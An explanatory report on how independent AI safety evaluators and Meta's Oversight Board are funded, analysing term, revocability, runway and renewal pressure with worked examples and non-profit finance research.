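# Stability and independence of AI safety organisations funded by AI companies

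## Who pays independent AI safety organisations, and on what terms

Independent AI safety organisations operate outside the AI companies. They test AI systems, study how those systems might cause harm, or pay others to do so. Most are nonprofits, and most are small. Their funding comes from a mix of charitable foundations, wealthy donors, government contracts, private investors and, in some cases, the companies whose systems they study. A company that supports one of them is its *sponsor*. A sponsor may provide money, free use of a model or early access to one. For a group whose work is testing models, such access can matter as much as a grant.

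In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. At the end of that month, they and four other firms signed a White House document that promised work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Nobody had settled who would pay for this work. CNBC listed funding among the unanswered questions in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding it.

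### Who receives the support

An *evaluator* tests AI models or checks a company's safety practices. The usual example is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR as one of four *embedded assessors*, which are evaluators whose staff work inside the company for an agreed period with agreed access.

An *intermediary body* stands between the companies and either the public or researchers. It may be a standards group, a review board or a pooled grant fund such as the AI Safety Fund, which combines company and philanthropic money. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is also an intermediary body, although it does not work on AI safety.

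A *research group* studies AI and its risks without necessarily judging any one company's product. One example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the danger of people losing control of AI systems. The categories overlap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists among its projects model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot with Anthropic in 2024.

### How the support arrives

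An organisation can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its purpose, including rent and salaries, whereas a project grant pays for a named piece of work. A group that relies on project grants can have nobody free to follow up an unexpected result, because every salary is tied to a project.

A sponsor that pays a fee becomes a customer. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for favourable findings, the crudest incentive, but OpenAI keeps its other rights as a customer. The contract excerpts published with the post require assessors to submit research publications to the company for written approval.

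Membership dues fund associations that companies join, such as standards groups. Having several paying members protects an association against the loss of any one, but those members often govern it too.

*In-kind support* means help other than money, chiefly free model use, computing or staff time. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls significant free tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter the use of their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it took no payment for a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. In-kind support is easy to overlook in a set of accounts. It is also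 hard for an evaluator to replace, because another foundation can make up for a lost grant but only OpenAI can provide access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

Safety organisations also receive gifts, sometimes large, from people or foundations whose wealth comes from an AI company. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* attributes 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue to unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and a further 6% to unrestricted donations from those of OpenAI employees.

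The table gives the common pattern for each route; individual agreements depart from it.

| Route | Usual term | Who can stop it | What the sponsor expects in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | A single payment, sometimes a pledge over several years | The donor, before the next payment | No set product; perhaps a yearly account of the work |
| Project grant | The length of the project | The sponsor, by holding back a later instalment or declining to renew | The named piece of work, with progress reports |
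| Fee for a service | The length of the contract | Either party, under the contract's notice terms | A test, review or report, often with a right to read it before publication |
| Membership dues | One year at a time | Each member, by leaving | A say in the body's affairs, and its services |
| In-kind support | One evaluation, or open-ended with no promise | The company, often at short notice | Findings it can use; care with confidential material |
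| Gift from AI company wealth | As for other gifts | The donor; the company has no direct power, though a fall in its share price may shrink the gift | As for other gifts |

### Term, revocability and income share

The *term* of an agreement is the period for which the sponsor has promised support, and the *end date* is its last day. The sponsor may well pay again afterwards but has not promised to. *Revocability* is the sponsor's power to stop support before the end date. *Income share* is the fraction of the recipient's income that one sponsor provides.

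A funding agreement can be less secure than its stated length suggests. For example, a company might promise an evaluator $3 million over three years, paid in instalments of $1 million each January, and keep the right to cancel on 90 days' notice. The announcement will describe three years of funding, but the evaluator can count only on the instalments it has already received. A careful director would not sign a three-year lease that relied on the rest.

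A sponsor's share of an organisation's income depends on who counts as one sponsor. Transluce received nothing from AI companies themselves in 2025, so each company's share was zero. If a company's staff are counted as a single sponsor, Anthropic's share was close to a third. One reason to count employees separately is that they don't decide together where to give, and their managers cannot cancel a private donation. But many of them hold wealth that rises and falls with the same company, which is a reason to count them together.

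The 38% also depends on how Transluce defines employees and funding. It counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift, so the figure excludes money from someone who had resigned a month earlier. It counts donations and revenue as funding, but not computing credits, which it has committed to disclosing separately in the research that uses them. A cash figure leaves out even more for METR, which receives no cash income from the companies but relies heavily on their models for its work.

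The three properties matter mainly in combination. A sponsor that provides 5% of an organisation's income and can withdraw on a month's notice is a nuisance at worst, but a sponsor that provides 70% on the same terms could force the organisation to close. If the sponsor has paid five years of that funding in advance and cannot take it back, the risk is lower until perhaps the fourth year, when the director starts to think about the next agreement. From then on the sponsor has *renewal pressure*, which is influence that comes from the recipient's hope of another grant or contract, whether or not anyone at the company tries to use it.

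### Runway and irrevocable trusts

*Runway* is how long an organisation can keep operating on its reserves once a source of income stops. The sum is simple:

runway in months = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income that remains)

Suppose a group spends $500,000 a month, just covers its costs, and has $2.4 million in reserve. If it lost a sponsor that provided 40% of its income, it would be short by $200,000 a month and have a year to find a replacement or shrink. If the sponsor provided 80%, it would have six months. How long a group can last after losing a sponsor therefore depends on that sponsor's share of its income as well as on its reserves, so a group with modest reserves and many small donors can be safer than a richer one with a single patron.

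An *irrevocable trust* is a legal fund whose money the giver cannot take back. Trustees hold the money and spend it on the purpose set out in the trust's founding document. Meta has used one to pay for its Oversight Board. The trust protects only money already paid in. If it holds enough to cover the recipient's costs for eighteen months, the recipient's funding is secure for that long, but the sponsor doesn't have to add more unless it has separately bound itself to do so.

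### Whether the money will last, and whether the payer can steer the work

Discussions of funding often merge stability, meaning whether the money will continue, with independence, meaning whether the sponsor can influence what the organisation studies, how it does the work, and what it publishes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence involves more than not taking payment. An auditor also has to consider whether publishing an unflattering report will lose it future business, so concerns about stability can affect independence.

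Interests other than grants and fees can also influence an evaluator. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point to assessors who still hold shares in a former employer they are assessing, and to those who may later want a job at a company they are assessing. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators and research organisations, tried to set minimum standards in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its terms, an AI company should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

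Some critics consider that minimum too low. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that an organisation cannot simply declare itself independent; a reasonable outsider would have to see it as free of undue influence. He takes this test partly from METR's conflict-of-interest policy and applies it to the Forum's members, tracing the money and staff that move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. He documents ties but does not identify any finding that they altered, and says he is concerned more with the structure, and public trust in it, than with anyone's conduct. Public trust and conduct both matter to an evaluator, whose reports are of little use if nobody believes them, but they require different evidence.

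Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is about the closest the field has come to funding that is stable but dependent. Accenture's staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. An expectation is weaker than a contractual promise, but five years is a long time in a field where, as Koivula and Tlaie complain, philanthropic money is unpredictable. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This business relationship is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other business, which the Forum published the day Anthropic announced the deal.

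Accenture's size arguably makes it safer, since it could lose Anthropic's evaluation fees and carry on, while a nonprofit with thirty staff might fold. But Accenture and Anthropic also work together to sell AI tools to businesses, so a harsh report could put more than the fees at risk. NPR noted that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic wrote that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, so it seems to regard direct payment as a stopgap.

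Redwood Research shows the opposite combination. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, cites tax filings showing that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood had reserves, so it kept working and spent $2.9 million in 2024. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. If it could spend all of the remainder, that would last about 27 months at the 2024 rate with no new income. The fall in revenue may overstate the shock, because under standard American accounting a nonprofit generally records a firm multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. A year with almost no revenue can therefore follow a year that included money meant for both. Even so, an organisation whose annual income can fall by more than 99% cannot plan on income alone.

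The only Redwood donor named in the essay is Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which has given it about $25 million. This money did not come from an AI company, so a company that disliked a Redwood paper could not cancel the grants. The essay's writer would not call this full independence, because Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president. The writer found no evidence that his job had directly influenced any grant.

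## How end dates and withdrawal rights affect a funded organisation

Redwood's reserves let it keep working through a year of almost no revenue. But a funding contract affects an organisation long before the money stops, because its director hires people and picks projects based on how long the income is likely to last.

This example uses a hypothetical evaluator, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The evaluator spends $10 million a year. One AI company provides 60% of that, or $500,000 a month, under a two-year grant worth $12 million. The evaluator holds $4 million in reserve. If it lost the company's funding, it would need 12 months to raise the same amount elsewhere.

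### From the award to the renewal decision

The sponsor can influence which subjects are studied before it has paid anything. A director who thinks the sponsor will not fund an idea may leave it out of the application, and nobody outside the organisation will know it existed. When the award comes, the evaluator has 24 months of promised income and has to grow quickly to use it. In a 2025 dissertation on American non-profits, *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, Choi notes that a sudden rise in income can disrupt an organisation's plans much as a fall can, because the organisation may struggle to expand fast enough.

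Recruitment uses up part of a 24-month grant. If a specialist takes four months to find and two more to become useful, the grant pays for 18 months of that person's full work. A candidate who would have to give up a permanent job will ask what happens when the grant ends. The director can offer a permanent post and risk being unable to fund it later, or offer a fixed-term post and lose some of the candidates. The grant is long enough for an 18-month study, but not for one that follows a company's models over four years, unless somebody else promises to pay for the second half.

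A sponsor's right to cancel on three months' notice shortens the organisation's planning horizon further, because the director can then promise a recruit only three months of the sponsor's money, plus whatever the reserves allow. Even if the sponsor never uses this right, contractors and quick tests start to look more sensible than permanent staff and slow investigations.

At the start of the second year, the evaluator has 12 months of funding left, which is as long as it would need to replace the sponsor. A cautious director starts looking for other money then, which leaves less time for research. Some staff will start looking for other jobs, probably beginning with those who can most easily find one. Choi links unsteady revenue to difficulty keeping staff and meeting fixed costs, though the evidence comes from non-profits in general rather than AI evaluators. The end date also affects what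 the evaluator studies. A benchmark that will produce results by the spring helps the case for renewal, whereas an open-ended search for hidden faults may not have found anything by then.

Suppose that during renewal talks, two months before the decision, the evaluator finishes a critical report on the sponsor's newest model. It can publish on schedule, hold the report until the sponsor has signed, soften the summary, or publish this report and choose a less sensitive subject next time. Holding the report leaves the findings intact, so it probably feels like the smallest concession. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so by the time the sponsor signs, the report may describe a model that few people still use.

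If the sponsor renews, the evaluator spends the first months of the new grant replacing the researchers who have already left. If the sponsor declines, the evaluator usually reduces services, cuts staff or delays projects, which are the responses Choi lists for any non-profit whose revenue falls. Long projects are easy to cut then because their results are furthest away.

### How much notice the organisation needs

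The damage from a lost sponsor depends on the race between the notice period and the search for new money:

shortfall = (months to find new income − months of notice) × monthly income lost − reserves

With three months' notice, the hypothetical evaluator loses $500,000 a month for nine months, a total of $4.5 million. It has $4 million in reserve, so it falls $500,000 short. With 12 months' notice, the new income starts when the old income stops.

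| Notice | Months without the money | Income lost | Reserves after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $6.0m | −$2.0m |
| 3 months | 9 | $4.5m | −$0.5m |
| 4 months | 8 | $4.0m | $0 |
| 6 months | 6 | $3.0m | $1.0m |
| 12 months | 0 | $0 | $4.0m |

Each extra month of notice is worth as much to this organisation as another $500,000 in reserves. Offering longer notice costs little for a sponsor that does not expect to leave. If the sponsor cannot revoke a grant, a fixed end date works like notice given on the day of signing, as long as the evaluator doesn't assume renewal.

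The evaluator could cover the $0.5 million gap by cutting its spending by 5% for a year from the day it received notice. But the director does not know on that day that new money will come in month 12. If the search for funding takes 15 months, the gap grows to $2 million. If the search fails, the evaluator has to shrink to the $4 million a year that it gets from elsewhere, and the longer it waits to do so, the less it has left for redundancy pay. A prudent director may therefore dismiss people during the notice period, while the sponsor is still paying, and later find that this was unnecessary.

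The calculation is also too pessimistic in assuming that new income arrives all at once, which rarely happens. If income built up evenly over the 12 months, the evaluator would need only about $1.5 million from its reserves and would survive comfortably. But the calculation may be too optimistic about the $4 million, because a donor may have set some of it aside for a particular project. Choi also cites Calabrese (2017), who found that operating reserves play a limited part in how non-profits respond to unforeseen shocks, so a reserve that could cover a gap may not do so in practice.

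### The price of a critical report

Renewal pressure can be written as a simple expected cost:

renewal pressure = fall in the chance of renewal caused by a critical report × renewal money the organisation could not replace

Suppose the evaluator estimates its chance of renewal at 0.8 if it does not publish the critical report and 0.6 if it does. A two-year renewal is worth $12 million. If the evaluator could replace none of that money, publishing would have an expected cost of 0.2 × $12 million, or $2.4 million. If it could replace half, the expected cost would be $1.2 million. By comparison, producing such a report might cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

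The pressure on an evaluator depends on how likely its director thinks the sponsor is to refuse further funding in response to criticism. Even a vindictive sponsor therefore exerts no pressure on an evaluator that trusts it until the refusal arrives. A company's assurance that it welcomes criticism has some value because it can reduce the director's fear of a refusal, but an outsider cannot easily check whether it has done so.

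An evaluator faces no pressure over renewal if its funding is certain to end, or certain to be renewed, whatever it publishes. Between these extremes, the pressure can be large. An organisation with a 10% chance of renewal has at most a tenth of the money to lose in expectation, while one that is fairly confident of renewal has much more to lose. Friendly relations with a sponsor can therefore increase the pressure, unless the friendship would survive a bad report.

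Advance notice of non-renewal reduces renewal pressure as well as the risk of a funding gap. If the company refuses renewal three months before the end date, the imaginary evaluator goes nine months without the money before replacing it. It permanently loses $4.5 million of the $12 million, so the expected cost of the critical report is $0.9 million. If the company had to decide a full year before the end date, the evaluator would lose nothing and the expected cost would be zero. This result assumes that new money exists and takes 12 months to find. The result does not hold for early access to an unreleased model.

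### Three contracts compared

A *final grant* has an end date and cannot be renewed, so the critical report cannot reduce the chance of renewal. However, the imaginary evaluator would be certain to lose $6 million a year on a known date. Although it would have 24 months to prepare, twice as long as it needs, it would still have to do the preparation.

Under a *renewable grant*, the evaluator keeps the current $12 million whatever it publishes, but the possibility of losing the next $12 million puts pressure on it.

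A grant that is *revocable during its term* also puts the current money at risk. Six months into the two-year term, the company has paid $3 million and still has $9 million to pay. If it can cancel on three months' notice, it must pay $1.5 million of that and can withhold $7.5 million. Suppose that the critical report raises the chance of cancellation by ten percentage points. If the evaluator could replace none of the money, this adds $0.75 million to the $2.4 million of renewal pressure, for a total of $3.15 million. (The fall in the chance of renewal from 0.8 to 0.6 already includes the cases in which the company has cancelled.)

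| | Final grant | Renewable grant | Renewable grant, revocable during its term |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a critical report puts at risk | Nothing from this sponsor | The renewal | The renewal and the unpaid part of the current grant |
| Warning before the money stops | The whole term | From the refusal to the end date | The notice period |
| Income from the sponsor after the end date | None | Possible | Possible |
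| When pressure is likely to be strongest | Not applicable | As the renewal decision approaches | From the start of the grant |
| Expected cost of the report in the example | $0 | $2.4m | $3.15m |

A funder's right to withdraw a grant matters most early on, when renewal is still a distant concern, because the unpaid part shrinks with every payment. A final grant can also be revocable. The organisation is then no longer under pressure to win a renewal, but the risk of losing the unpaid money still puts pressure on it.

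A final grant removes renewal pressure only if the recipient believes it is final. Companies change their minds, and an organisation about to lose 60% of its income has good reason to hope its sponsor will. Meta's Oversight Board has a funding end date, but an end date alone does not rule out another payment. A sponsor that has once paid again after a "final" grant will find it hard to convince the next recipient that its grant is final.

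The figures above omit many factors, some of which would increase the pressure. An evaluator under a final grant from one AI company may hope for money from another and worry about getting a reputation for being difficult. Its staff may want jobs at either company. A director may also fear closure more than an average of gains and losses implies, because an organisation that runs out of money cannot recover in later years.

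Reputation can also give an evaluator a reason to be tough. A tough report may attract foundations that want an evaluator willing to criticise, and a known habit of softening reports would make all of the evaluator's work less useful. The sponsor, too, risks its reputation if it drops an evaluator straight after an unfavourable report. The calculations assume that the recipient has already been chosen, but a company that chooses agreeable organisations has little need to put pressure on them later. The calculations also don't show how directors behave in practice, which requires evidence such as experiments on paid auditors.

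### What research on non-profit finance supports

In 1978, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out a general form of this reasoning, called *resource dependence theory*. In Choi's summary, organisations need resources they do not control, and whoever provides those resources gains influence over their strategy and decisions. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, describes a refinement by Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), who distinguished the imbalance of power between two organisations from how much each depends on the other. The weaker side can improve its position without the stronger side's consent by needing the resource less or by finding it elsewhere. Finding it elsewhere reduces the second term of the renewal-pressure expression.

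That expression has no separate term for mutual dependence, but it matters for AI evaluators. A company that has publicly promised outside evaluation needs a credible evaluator. If few organisations can do the work, the company may hesitate to drop one, and the chance of renewal should fall less after a critical report.

Some studies support the link between dependence and control. Choi cites Guo (2007), who found that non-profits more dependent on government money tended to have less independent and less representative boards, and Mitchell (2014), who found that American non-profits with several revenue sources faced less outside control. These findings fit the theory, but they concern general control, not whether a sponsor altered a published result.

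A larger body of research examines whether a mix of income makes a non-profit more stable. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that it does, particularly when an organisation relies more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. Organisations that relied mainly on contributions had more volatile revenue. According to *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, the study covered almost 300,000 American non-profits from 1991 to 2003, and an organisation's size mattered more than its mix of income. These findings are not encouraging for AI safety organisations, most of which are small and rely on contributions.

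Choi's dissertation estimates how much steadier revenue is when income is more varied, using data on 10,661 American non-profits from 2004 to 2012. It measures volatility as how far each organisation's revenue strayed from its own trend, and scores the mix of income from 0 (a single type) to 1 (an even spread across government grants, private donations, fees and investments). A move from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall in volatility of 0.19 points, about 18% of the average of 1.06, but hardly any organisation could make that change. A more ordinary rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a fall of about 5%. The association was stronger among "public and social benefit" organisations, which are probably the nearest fit for AI safety groups. For them, the full move was associated with a fall of 0.51 points, and average volatility ranged from 1.63 to 2.28 over the period.

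These modest figures do not fully measure the danger from a dominant sponsor. Choi's score counts types of income, not payers. If the imaginary evaluator received 60% of its money as a company grant and 40% from foundations, all of it would count as private donations and the score would be 0. If the company paid the same 60% as a fee, the score would rise to 0.64, although the company could leave just as easily. The measure of volatility also treats an unexpected gift like an unexpected loss. Choi kept only organisations with at least seven years of records out of nine, which would exclude one that lost its main sponsor in 2006 and closed.

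*Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* comes closer to the problem because it treats extreme losses of revenue separately from ordinary variation. The most relevant finding that Choi reports is from a study of German non-profit sports clubs by Wicker and colleagues (2015), which found that a mix of income protected clubs better against their own misfortunes, such as the loss of a key sponsor, than against trouble in the whole economy. Sports clubs are very different from AI evaluators, but losing a key sponsor is the same kind of loss as losing an AI company's funding.

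Overall, the evidence for diversifying revenue is weaker than the standard advice to non-profits suggests. According to Choi, a 2019 meta-analysis by ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager and a similar one by Lu and colleagues found little or no effect on financial vulnerability. In their Nonprofit Quarterly article, *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Hung and Hager call the findings messy and conflicting. One reason is that the studies used "financial health" to mean anything from growth to survival. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which used data on 11,335 emergency non-profits from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification harmed them.

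Costs explain some of the disagreement. Every new source takes staff time, and Nonprofit Quarterly points out that an organisation skilled at winning donations does not quickly become skilled at winning grants or selling services. A new source may also cost more than it brings in at first. An evaluator with thirty staff could easily spend two salaries on applications and reports to funders. Choi adds that new sources need planning and long relationships, so an organisation can't build them quickly once a crisis has begun. This supports the assumption that the search for replacement money is long, but not the figure of 12 months.

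A small second source may still be worth having. William Foster of the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for non-profits, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that Carroll and Stater's study showed that the first 5 or 10 percent of diversification matters most. This may partly reflect how researchers usually score diversification, which is by squaring each source's share of income. On such a score, moving from one source to a 90/10 split achieves 36% of the gain from moving to an even split between two. *Financing Canadian Charities* notes that research has generally assumed a straight-line relationship between diversity of income and financial condition, so it is uncertain how much diversification is best. A source providing 10% of an evaluator's income would also do little to help if the evaluator lost the rest.

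The imaginary evaluator would gain more by halving its sponsor's share. If two AI companies each paid 30%, losing one with three months' notice would cost $2.25 million, which the reserves could cover. But both might leave together. Choi uses portfolio theory to explain the benefits of diversification, and that theory assumes that one source may hold up when another falls. A slump in AI investment could hit both companies in the same quarter, and a report critical of the whole industry could offend both. If both left, the evaluator would again be $0.5 million short. A foundation with no AI holdings would be a safer second source, even if it gave no more than the second company.

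## When the sponsor sets an end date: Meta's Oversight Board and fact-checkers

Meta's Oversight Board and the American fact-checkers that Meta used to pay deal with social media posts and are not AI safety organisations, but their funding histories are unusually well documented. Meta gave them very different amounts of warning. By April 2026 the board knew that its money might stop after 2028. The fact-checkers learned in January 2025 that Meta was dropping them, and Meta had replaced them by late April.

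### How Meta pays the board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board after a series of scandals. Until then, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the final say over every post on its platforms, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as an independent body of 20 experts from around the world. Users can appeal to it against Meta's decisions, and Meta can refer hard cases itself. The board takes only a tiny fraction of the cases people send it. Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but can reject.

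No law backs these arrangements. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law-journal critique, says the board "exists at the whim of its creator". Meta has limited its own power in some ways. It says it cannot fire board members, and that none of them may be a current or former employee or the spouse of a current one. These rules protect board members from the company, but they don't oblige it to keep paying for a board.

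Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust it set up in 2019. When the trust announced a second large contribution, the board explained that Meta could not take back what it had paid in, and that the trust could spend the money only on funding, managing and overseeing the board.

| Announced | Meta's commitment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
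| 28 May 2026 | A further $13 million, as reported by Reuters |

These commitments are hard to total. The board had received more than $280 million by April 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, but the first two contributions alone come to $280 million. The figure may have been out of date, or the 2024 commitment may have partly described how Meta would release money it had already promised.

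### The cuts and the top-up

In December 2025, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Meta had funded the Oversight Board for the next two years. But on 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Meta had also told board members that it might stop funding the board altogether after 2028.

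The two sides were still negotiating. One possibility was a split from Meta, in which the board's trust would create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. A summary of the same report, Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026), adds that ending all funding was not Meta's "preferred option", but that the sources did not know what the board would have to change to get more money. A recipient that has to guess its sponsor's conditions cannot accept or refuse them in public, and may give up more than the sponsor would have asked for.

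Later in April, Engadget reported that Meta was paying the board in instalments and that the 2028 instalment was smaller than the earlier ones. A source familiar with the board said that Meta had paid only half of the 2028 instalment while the talks continued. A Meta spokesperson pointed to earlier reports that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and said that "nothing has changed".

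On 28 May, the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that a "top-up" to the irrevocable trust would secure the board's operations through 2028. He did not give the amount, but Reuters reported it as $13 million in a story carried by CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

The $13 million top-up was less generous than some headlines implied. At the 2024 rate of $30 million a year, it would fund the board for about five months. It also didn't change the end date. Meta had said in April that it was already committed through 2028, and Carozza promised nothing for 2029 in the announcement. Most likely, the board's existing money would not have lasted through 2028, and Meta agreed to cover some or all of the shortfall. It is unclear whether the $13 million included the unpaid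 half of the 2028 tranche.

### What the trust could not protect

The trust worked as Meta and the trustees intended. Meta reportedly lost enthusiasm for the board, cut its budget and considered leaving, but nobody has reported that Meta recovered any of the money it had already paid into the trust. Without the trust, Meta could have closed the board at short notice by stopping its payments.

The money that Meta had promised but not yet paid was less secure. Suppose the 2028 tranche was $20 million (the real figure is not public) and Meta had transferred half. The trustees would own that $10 million outright, but for the other $10 million they would have only Meta's promise. They might be able to enforce it in court, depending on its wording. But they would have no promise of funding after 2028, and suing their only sponsor could hurt talks about 2029.

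Paying in tranches therefore weakens an irrevocable trust. If Meta had paid for all three years in 2024, it could not have cut the budget in 2026 when its priorities changed. Engadget reports that Meta made the half-payment during talks that covered whether the board could work for other companies. No source claims that Meta held the money back to get its way in those talks, but the board's negotiators must have known that it could.

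Two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that a company must not be able to control an overseer's decisions by "clawing back funding". The trust meets that condition, but Meta can have much the same influence by declining to fund the trust again.

Because Meta has left open whether it will pay again after 2028, the board also faces renewal pressure.

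### The board's approach to AI companies

The board has more than two and a half years' warning and has been looking for another sponsor. In December 2025, Carozza told Engadget that it had held "really preliminary" discussions with AI companies, but he declined to name them. By April 2026, according to Engadget's source, some AI companies had privately indicated that they would be open to working with the board, although none had shown interest publicly.

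But the board cannot take on another company without Meta's agreement. Engadget reported that Meta would have to approve changes to the board's governing legal documents, which would probably require the consent of top executives. The board raised the matter with Meta in autumn 2025. By April, Meta's officials had not indicated whether the company would agree. When the top-up arrived, Tolomia (2026) still described this as an open question in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

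Meta has amended the documents before, when the trust paid for a new organisation to settle disputes about content moderation in Europe. AI companies are a harder case because Meta competes with them. For five years, board members have received confidential briefings on how Meta's moderation systems work, and the company may not want them to advise its rivals. The board also lost one of its strongest supporters inside Meta when Nick Clegg, the president of global affairs, left in 2025.

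Meta has been more supportive of the idea in public. In March, Turner (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the board was "increasingly positioned to serve as an industry-wide resource", two weeks before Platformer reported that Meta might stop paying for it.

Meta's control over the documents makes the long warning much less valuable. The board can talk to AI companies now, but it cannot sign a contract with one until Meta agrees. If Meta took until the end of 2027 to decide, the board would have one year left rather than nearly three. The restriction on the trust's spending probably adds to the difficulty. It stops Meta from diverting the money, but it may also stop the trustees from spending it on work for another company.

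The board has meanwhile tried to interest AI companies in other ways. After Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, the board published a long analysis in which board member Suzanne Nossel argued that Claude needed the kind of oversight the board gives Meta. She denied that she was directly pitching the board's services to Anthropic. In July 2026, the board released its own research on AI models, which Bell (2026) covered in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. On 1 October it addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). As Engadget pointed out, board members have an obvious interest in concluding that AI needs independent oversight. They may still be right, but their case is best read partly as a bid for work.

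### Whether the board's criticism changed

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who chronicled the board's creation, told Platformer in December 2025 that the funding "limits [board members'] willingness to push back", because many of them earn a good salary that they would rather not lose.

Events in 2025 gave her some support. In January, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on hate speech. It had not consulted the board, which welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking in a statement that Platformer called "bizarrely upbeat". Over the following months, the press reported that Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that the company had projected $16 billion in 2024 revenue from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Current and former employees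 testified that Meta had suppressed research into child safety in virtual reality. The board said little or nothing about these allegations, many of which Meta denies or disputes.

Carozza agreed that the board could speak more freely about such issues, but he explained its silence differently. People had compared the board to a court from the start, and it had come to act like one, waiting for cases and ruling on the facts in front of it. "I think that has constrained us," he said. His explanation is compatible with Klonick's, since a board worried about money might find judicial restraint comfortable.

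The board seems to have become more critical of Meta as the cuts approached, whereas it should have become less critical if worry about money were the main cause of its restraint. Its mild statement of January 2025 came when Meta had recently promised three years of funding. In April 2025 it accused Meta of acting "hastily" in dismantling its American fact-checking. Carozza said at the time that all signals pointed to Meta remaining committed to the board, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), so members may not have felt they were risking much.

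The board faced a better test in March 2026, a week before Platformer reported the cuts, when it published its advice on Meta's plan to replace fact-checkers in other countries. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reported that the board warned of real harm in conflict zones, in repressive states and before elections. The board also doubted that the design of the replacement suited Meta's purpose. It did not ask Meta to abandon the plan, but the advice was plainly unwelcome, and the board gave it while its budget was under negotiation.

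The board continued to criticise Meta after the top-up. A week later, it raised concerns about due process in how Meta bans accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). In September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). On 20 October it criticised the removal of posts about the anti-Trump "No Kings" movement and a Brazilian election, which Meta blamed on technical faults (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

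Although some of the board's publications were hostile to Meta, its response was largely favourable when Meta decided to rely more on AI to moderate posts. The board's paper *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* listed several likely benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for human reviewers. It also called for independent oversight during the change, which is the service the board provides. The favourable parts may simply reflect members' views, since the board had been asking for some of these improvements for years.

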